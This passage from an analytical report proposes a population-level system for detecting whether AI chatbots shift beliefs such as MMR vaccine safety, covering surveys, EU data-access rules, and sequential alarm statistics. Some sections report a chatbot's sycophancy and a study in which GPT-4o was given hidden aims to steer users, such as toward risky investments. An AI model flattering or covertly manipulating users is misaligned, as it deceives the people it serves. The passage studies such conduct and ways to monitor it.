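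After the episode, OpenAI announced that it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Those tests should catch a repeat of the same fault, but a slant in answers about vaccines would need a separate test.

### Manipulative text is a poor guide to changed minds

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs that flag manipulative answers can detect when people's beliefs have changed. If they can, a developer could run them over its logs instead of surveying people. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some got a version with a hidden aim, which was either helpful or harmful, such as promoting risky investments. Everyone rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the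 conversation.

The researchers then applied nine scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight had practically no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief change between people.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's new rating from the conversation. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model's typical error was still 20 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the real changes (about 22). Giving the models people's personality scores and backgrounds made little difference.

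A population monitor doesn't need to predict each person's reaction, since individual differences average out over many conversations. The experiment was too small to rule out modest average effects. If a detector flagged half of the conversations, 1,035 people would be enough to reliably find a difference of about 2.7 points in the size of belief changes between flagged and unflagged conversations, but not a difference of 1 point. Detectors might therefore still help compare averages, but nobody has shown that they do. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so even a program that predicted those ratings perfectly might be wrong about lasting change.

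Records of what chatbots write are better suited to showing when the answers changed, and in which direction, than to measuring how much they influenced people. Measuring that influence requires experiments and surveys of people.

### Who can see the data

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act may soon give some outside researchers access to developers' data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service to fall under the act's strictest rules (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

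Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will be able to request internal data under Article 40(4) of the DSA to study systemic risks, including risks to public health. A national regulator has to approve the researchers first, as Agence Europe reports in *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Article 40(12) also gives researchers without this approval a right to publicly accessible data on the service, but that right is of little use here because most chatbot conversations are not public.

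These duties apply to OpenAI only from January 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody could yet use them to obtain ChatGPT data. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT they cover, because the designation rests on the search function and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function as a related system, but the Commission has not decided. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible and expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine. If only searches count, a parent's question about MMR might be in the data only if ChatGPT searched the web to answer it.

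Access may also be slow in practice. According to EU Reporter (2025), by October 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings about researchers' access to data at four platforms. These were social media platforms that had been under the act for much longer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce in their most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to start in August 2026. The code covers strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which does not obviously include an accidental slant in vaccine answers. Signatories also report mainly to the Commission, so the code does little to help outside researchers find out what a chatbot told parents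 in the past.

### Privacy and commercial objections

People tell chatbots things they would not post online, and removing names does not remove every risk. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool, acknowledges that personal details could slip through if several safeguards fail on the same conversation. It also warns that grouped data could reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying anyone in it. That is a serious objection for Somali families in Minnesota, who already had reason to fear health records sorted by origin.

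Protecting small groups can also hide them. If 40 parents a week ask about MMR in Somali, a program that drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations will delete theirs every week. Counting by month would give about 160 conversations, enough to keep, but the warning would come later.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to share data with researchers. Metaxa and Engler point out that doing so can lead to public criticism, and that social media companies cooperated with outside researchers only intermittently and half-heartedly. They argue that AI companies would improve their reputations by taking part. That is probably true of companies whose chatbots do well, but it gives the others no reason to volunteer. Requiring every large developer to publish the same few counts would be fairer, and would reveal much less than handing over conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published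 the instructions they used to classify Claude's conversations, so other developers could already run the same analysis on their own logs.

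## A monitoring system for one belief, worked through

A monitoring system would have to combine saved chatbot answers, surveys and vaccination records, because each covers one part of the path from a chatbot to an outbreak. The plan below illustrates this with a hypothetical system for the United States that tracks one belief, that the MMR vaccine is safe.

Suppose chatbots' answers about MMR start to become slightly more discouraging in January 2027, and a large measles outbreak begins in January 2033. The six-year gap is invented but plausible. Minnesota's 2017 outbreak came about eight years after vaccination rates in the state's Somali community started to fall, and Britain's largest epidemic took longer to arrive. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long before the outbreak each layer of the system could first show a change.

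| Layer | What the agency measures | How often | In whom | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | How harmful the answers make MMR sound | Weekly | Main chatbots, in each widely spoken language | 6 years |
| Use | How many parents ask chatbots about vaccines | Quarterly | Survey panel and developers' users | Nearly 6 years |
| Beliefs | Ratings of MMR safety | Quarterly | Fixed panel of adults, plus new parents | Nearly 5 years |
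| Appointments and exemptions | Late infant vaccines, missed MMR appointments, new exemptions | Monthly, exemptions yearly | Infants and school entrants | About 5 years |
| Coverage by small area | Share of children with a first MMR dose | Quarterly | Children aged 16 months, by county and language | 4 to 5 years |
| Antibodies | Share of children with measles antibodies | Every 3 years | Several thousand children, by birth year | Up to 4 years |
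| Outbreak sizes | Average number of cases per outbreak | After each outbreak | All confirmed cases | 1 to 3 years |

School records alone would come too late, because children who turned one in January 2027 would not appear in the CDC's kindergarten figures until 2032. Measuring coverage at 16 months would provide data about five years earlier.

The order in which the layers change helps distinguish possible causes. If one chatbot's answers change first, followed by its users' beliefs and then their children's appointments, the chatbot is a plausible cause. If parents think worse of the vaccine but the saved chatbot answers stay the same, the agency should look first at news and politics. If parents miss more appointments but think no worse of the vaccine, clinics may have closed or shortened their hours.

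### What the less familiar layers add

Late infant vaccines are an early sign that a child may miss the first MMR dose. Masters, Goodwin Cartwright and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed or absent first dose of measles, mumps, and rubella vaccination*, followed 321,743 American children with regular access to care. The odds of having no MMR by age two were about seven times as high for children who had their two-month vaccines late as for those who had them on time. If 5% of the on-time group had no MMR, about 27% of the late group would have none. A clinic could contact the late group's families ten months before the MMR appointment, even without knowing whether doubt about vaccines or a transport problem caused the delay.

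Antibody surveys check whether the vaccination records are right. *Cross-sectional seroprevalence study of measles antibodies among children* compared 2,294 blood samples from Ireland in 2024 with recorded first-dose uptake. The recorded figure was on average 3.5 points higher than the share with antibodies for children born from 2006 to 2012, and 3.1 points lower for those born from 2013 to 2021. The estimate for a single birth year had a margin of error of about 4 points, so this layer can detect a large hidden gap but not a small drift.

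*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated conversations with AI can gradually change what people believe and how much evidence they want, usually without their noticing, and that the change can spread to family members who don't use AI. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. If it is right, asking parents whether a chatbot changed their mind will miss much of the effect, so the agency needs repeated ratings from both users and non-users.

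New parents could join the panel during pregnancy and leave after the child's second birthday, because a panel that followed the same parents for years would soon consist of people who had already made their vaccination decisions. A separate group of adults could stay on to show wider changes.

### Sequential alarms in vaccine safety

Doctors and regulators already face a similar problem with side effects. In late 1998 American infants began receiving RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999 there were reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and later studies found that the risk was more than 20 times as high from 3 to 14 days after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, according to Davis (2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*).

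The Vaccine Safety Datalink is designed to find such problems sooner. The CDC set it up in 1990, and 11 healthcare organisations now supply patient records, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. It covers more than 12 million people a year, according to slides from the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene (2026). For a new vaccine, researchers choose a few illnesses in advance and check each week whether they are more common after vaccination than in a comparison group.

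A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data each week for a year, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). Researchers therefore use sequential tests, which limit the overall chance of a false alarm across the whole period.

The Datalink's first method compared two explanations, no extra risk and an extra risk of a size chosen beforehand. If doctors record c cases where μ would be normal, the score for a risk r times as high as normal is

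c × ln(r) − (r − 1) × μ.

A positive score favours the extra risk and a negative one favours no extra risk. With 120 cases where 100 would be normal, the score is +1.9 for an r of 1.2 but −16.8 for an r of 2. A team looking for a 20% increase would see some evidence of danger, and a team looking for a doubling would see strong evidence of safety, in the same data. Davis recalls that this forced a change of method. The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed a version called maxSPRT, which uses whichever r of 1 or more fits the data best. When c is above μ, the score becomes

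c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ),

and the alarm sounds if it passes the limit.

Most alarms still turned out to be false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines, which produced ten alarms. Nine were false, for reasons including imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded illnesses, unsuitable comparison groups and chance. The tenth concerned MMRV, which adds chickenpox to the MMR vaccine. Children given MMRV had about twice the risk of seizures, mostly from fever, as children given separate MMR and chickenpox vaccines (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73 times).

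After that alarm, MMRV stayed in use, but the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose at 12 to 47 months unless the parents preferred the combined one. The Datalink was also useful when it found no increase in harm. After reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among teenagers who had received the meningitis vaccine Menactra, it showed no increase in cases, and vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study.

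Monitoring a belief would be harder, because the Datalink records who had the vaccine, while a survey seldom records what a chatbot told each person. The comparison group may also have heard the same claims from friends. Even when exposure data are good, *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* advises following this kind of early alarm with a large, well-designed study, because the first analysis can do little about confounding. An alarm about beliefs should likewise prompt further investigation.

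### A CUSUM for a slow drift

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simple sequential method for detecting slow drift in a belief. It adds up small departures from a baseline, so a run of slightly high readings can raise an alarm even if no single reading stands out.

Suppose that an agency surveys a fresh random sample of 10,000 people each quarter, and that 25% normally lean towards the myth that MMR causes autism. The standard error of one survey is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 10,000), or 0.433 percentage points. Let z be a quarter's departure from 25%, divided by that standard error. The running score is

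new score = max(0, old score + z − k).

Subtracting k each quarter stops ordinary noise from building up, and the score never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the score passes a limit, h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift one wants to detect, measured in standard errors. A common choice is 0.5, which here suits a shift of 0.43 points. The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 and shows the expected path, without sampling noise, when belief in the myth rises by 0.25 points a quarter.

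| Quarter | Total rise in belief | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 points | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 points | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.75 points | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 1.00 points | 2.31 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 1.25 points | 2.89 | 6.16 |

The alarm comes in the fifth quarter, after a rise of 1.25 points. Noise would usually shift the alarm by at most one quarter in either direction. If 25% of the new doubters refused the vaccine, coverage among the newest children would by then be only about 0.3 points lower, and coverage in the population as a whole would have barely changed.

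When there is no real change, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 931 quarters, or 230 years, according to tables published by the software company SAS. But an agency that tracked 500 beliefs this way would have a false alarm about every two quarters. Watching for falls as well as rises would double the rate. Raising h to 6 lengthens the interval for one belief to about 2,550 quarters, and in this example the expected path would still narrowly cross the limit in the fifth quarter.

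### Why real alarms would be less reliable

The figure of 931 quarters is correct only if the agency knows the baseline exactly. If it estimates the baseline from four earlier surveys, the estimate has a standard error of 0.22 points. An error of that size, in the direction that makes alarms more likely, would cause a false alarm every 38 quarters on average, about 24 times as often. Imprecise background rates also caused some of the Datalink's false alarms.

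Weighting also adds noise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel on science and health, it makes a sample about as precise as a simple random sample half its size. That loss would delay the alarm in the example to the sixth quarter, after a shift of 1.5 points. Interviewing the same people each time would reduce the noise, for the reasons given for panels above. With a correlation of 0.8 between waves and an equally precise baseline, the expected path would cross the limit in the third quarter.

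The hardest problem is that real opinion rises and falls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W26 Vaccine Perceived Safety Items* (2026) reports that 88% of American adults considered MMR safe in August 2022, 81% in October 2023, 86% in November 2024 and 83% in late 2025. Each of these waves had only about 1,600 answers, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall of 7 points followed by a rise of 5. A CUSUM with its baseline at the 2022 figure would have raised an alarm in October 2023, but most of the drop had reversed a year later.

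A summary can hide these fluctuations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Study finds declining perception of safety of Covid-19, flu, and MMR vaccines* compares late 2025 with 2022 and 2024 but leaves out 2023, which makes the decline look steadier than it was. Laura Gibson, an analyst at the centre, said it was unclear whether changes in federal vaccine recommendations had affected opinion or an earlier decline had continued.

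An agency can allow for wandering by including it in the noise. Suppose that belief in the myth naturally moves up and down by about 1 point from quarter to quarter, on top of sampling error. The alarm for the same drift would then come in the ninth quarter, after 2.25 points of drift. Even an infinite sample would bring it forward by only one quarter. These figures assume that each quarter's movement is independent of the last. A news story can hold opinion away from its usual level for a year, so false alarms would be more common than the tables suggest.

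Measuring comparison beliefs helps more here than surveying extra people. A change in how chatbots discuss MMR would be a poor explanation if trust in every vaccine fell by 2 points in the same quarter. The alarm deserves much more attention if trust falls only for MMR, and mostly among users of a chatbot whose answers have just changed.

### Choosing what to watch

Tracking hundreds of beliefs would waste staff time on false alarms, so the main list should be short. A belief belongs on the list if people act on it, the resulting harm is serious or slow to reverse, and chatbots discuss the belief often enough to have an influence. Each belief should also have a baseline and some record of what people later do.

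The evidence on whether the belief is true should also be settled, as it is for the claim that MMR causes autism. Researchers keep testing that claim, and CIDRAP's *No link between MMR vaccination before age 2 and autism* reports another large American study that found no connection. "Vaccines are perfectly safe" would be a bad choice because it is false, and a person who stopped believing it might have become better informed.

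An agency could keep a much longer list for exploration, as long as it treated an alarm from that list as a reason to collect new data. A second survey of different people would remove most of the false alarms, though not those caused by a faulty question or by real fluctuations in opinion.

For vaccination, the agency can work backwards from the herd immunity threshold. If coverage is falling by half a percentage point a year and a catch-up programme takes two years to work, the programme has to start while coverage is at least 1 point above the threshold. The threshold is somewhere between 94.5% and 97.4%, so the programme has to start before coverage drops below a level between 95.5% and 98.4%. Most American states are already below that, so they would need to start now.

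If nobody knows the threshold, or whether there is one, the agency can compare new readings with the belief's history. Suppose that distrust of the courts has stayed between 40% and 48% for fifteen years. A lasting move to 52% would justify an inquiry, even though no one can say that harm starts there. As with chatbot updates, the agency should compare each reading with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous reading. The baseline is only a reference point, since the old level of trust may have been too high. Tipping-point indicators could add a little evidence, but they produce too many false alarms to be relied on alone.

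### What already exists

The Global Pulse, a set of survey indicators from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research nonprofit, is the nearest thing to a population monitor for AI. Jackson describes it in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*. Every two months, it surveys people in many countries about how much AI they encounter, how far they trust it and how they expect it to affect their lives. One aim is to give early warning of social and political tension, for example if people expect AI to make life cheaper and then see prices rise.

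In its first results, chatbots came second only to family doctors when people ranked whom they trusted to act in their interest. People also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them. Parents may therefore give more weight to a chatbot's doubts about vaccines. But the indicators measure what people think about AI, and a chatbot could lower confidence in MMR without changing any of them. Adding a few questions about beliefs and repeating them with the same people would bring the project closer to the third layer of the plan.

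The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has looked at how to measure AI's effects themselves. For Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop and a review of 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment were the starting point. Only nine of the 86 claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies. Lai and colleagues propose that any serious attempt should answer four questions:

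- How can researchers reliably tell that someone used AI?
- What is the baseline?
- Is the system a controlled one, such as a hospital, or a sprawling one, such as a democracy?
- What else affects the outcome, and how can researchers allow for it?

The MMR plan does best on the second question because it can draw on decades of coverage records and several years of polling. Its result on the third is mixed, since clinics keep orderly records but people form beliefs in all kinds of settings. It does worst on the first because a parent may not remember, or may not say, that a chatbot influenced a decision. Lai and colleagues note that connecting AI use to health outcomes would require cooperation between AI companies and health providers and raise serious privacy concerns.

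*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a news outlet publishes an error, its competitors can point it out in public, but private conversations with AI have no common forum where anyone can contest a shared bias. Publishing the saved answers from the first layer would create a small forum of this kind.

### Acting before the cause is known

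An action should require more evidence if it is expensive or hard to undo. Before the first alarm, the agency could agree on how much evidence each action requires.

| Level | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One alarm in any layer | Look for data errors, then repeat the measurement with new people within a month |
| 2 | A confirmed fall in confidence, or more late infant vaccines | Send reminders, offer more appointments and give clinics time for parents' questions. Ask developers whether their answers changed |
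| 3 | Falling coverage at 16 months in an area, or growing outbreaks | Open catch-up clinics, vaccinate in schools and add outbreak staff. Ask developers to test recent updates with a holdout |
| 4 | Good evidence that a chatbot is lowering vaccination | Require the developer to change or withdraw the update responsible |

Only the fourth level depends on attribution. The cheaper actions can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose a reminder campaign in one district costs $20,000 and nine in ten alarms are false, as in the Datalink. Ten campaigns would cost $200,000, and one would be justified. If that one had a one-in-five chance of preventing an outbreak as expensive as Minnesota's in 2017, which cost $2.3 million, the expected saving would be $460,000. The other nine campaigns would still reach some children who had missed a dose for other reasons.

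Waiting for an outbreak to change parents' minds is risky. Weekly MMR doses more than tripled during Minnesota's 2017 outbreak, but there was no similar rise in central Ohio after its outbreak of 90 cases in 2022. Martoma and colleagues found that 53.6% of children in the clinic network there had received their first dose on time when the outbreak began, 53.8% a year later and 53.6% after 20 months.

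Acting wrongly does more harm at the higher levels. A public warning that confidence in MMR is collapsing could weaken the social norm that keeps parents vaccinating, and a false alarm would make the next warning less credible. Blaming a chatbot without good evidence could lead its developer to replace frank answers about side effects with vague reassurance, and could distract officials from a shortage of appointments. The agency should therefore publish its figures routinely, with their margins of error, and reserve public warnings for changes that appear in more than one layer.

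### The case against monitoring beliefs

The most serious objection is that a government could use this system to spread its own views or to find and punish dissent, because the system would show which beliefs were changing, in which groups, and which chatbot answers accompanied the change. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as harmful, and that person may be wrong. In 1999, parents would have been right to lose confidence in RotaShield, but a monitor that treated every loss of confidence as a harm would have raised an alarm.

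Supporters of the plan also can't assume that officials will share their view of vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new childhood vaccination schedule developed solely by federal officials, without the usual advisory committee process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. A health department that distrusted a vaccine could define rising confidence in it as the harm and press AI companies to change their models' answers accordingly.

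Officials can also let a monitor lapse. An article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes a study of 82 CDC databases that had been updated regularly. Updates to 38 had paused without explanation, and 33 of those covered vaccination. The article calls this an apparent attempt to withhold information. Whatever the reason, the system would be of little use if one agency could switch it off.

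As a safeguard, each healthcare organisation in the Datalink keeps its own patient records behind a firewall. A central team sends out a program, and the organisations return only the few counts the team needs. Davis warns against "mission creep", where researchers keep asking for one more variable until a simple monitor becomes a much larger one. He also credits the Datalink's success partly to ten-year funding and freedom from political pressure.

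A belief monitor would need stricter rules, because beliefs are more open to dispute than seizures. An independent body with several funders could run it, using volunteers who may leave at any time. The body should publish its questions, alarm limits and code in advance, report both rises and falls, and have no power to order changes to a chatbot. Before calling a fall in vaccine confidence harmful, it should ask vaccine-safety researchers whether parents have a good reason for it. It should not track political opinions, even though AI may influence them, because no neutral body could say which direction of change was harmful.

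These rules would reduce the danger but not remove it, since a later government could change them. But Annenberg and KFF already poll Americans about MMR, and anonymous surveys like theirs give a government little power over anyone. Most of the added danger would come from joining a named person's survey answers, chatbot conversations and medical records. Joining them would also be the best way to find out whether a chatbot had changed what parents did, but the agency should still keep them apart. Attribution would be weaker, but the first three action levels don't depend on attribution. For the fourth, the agency could rely on randomised tests with people who had agreed to take part.
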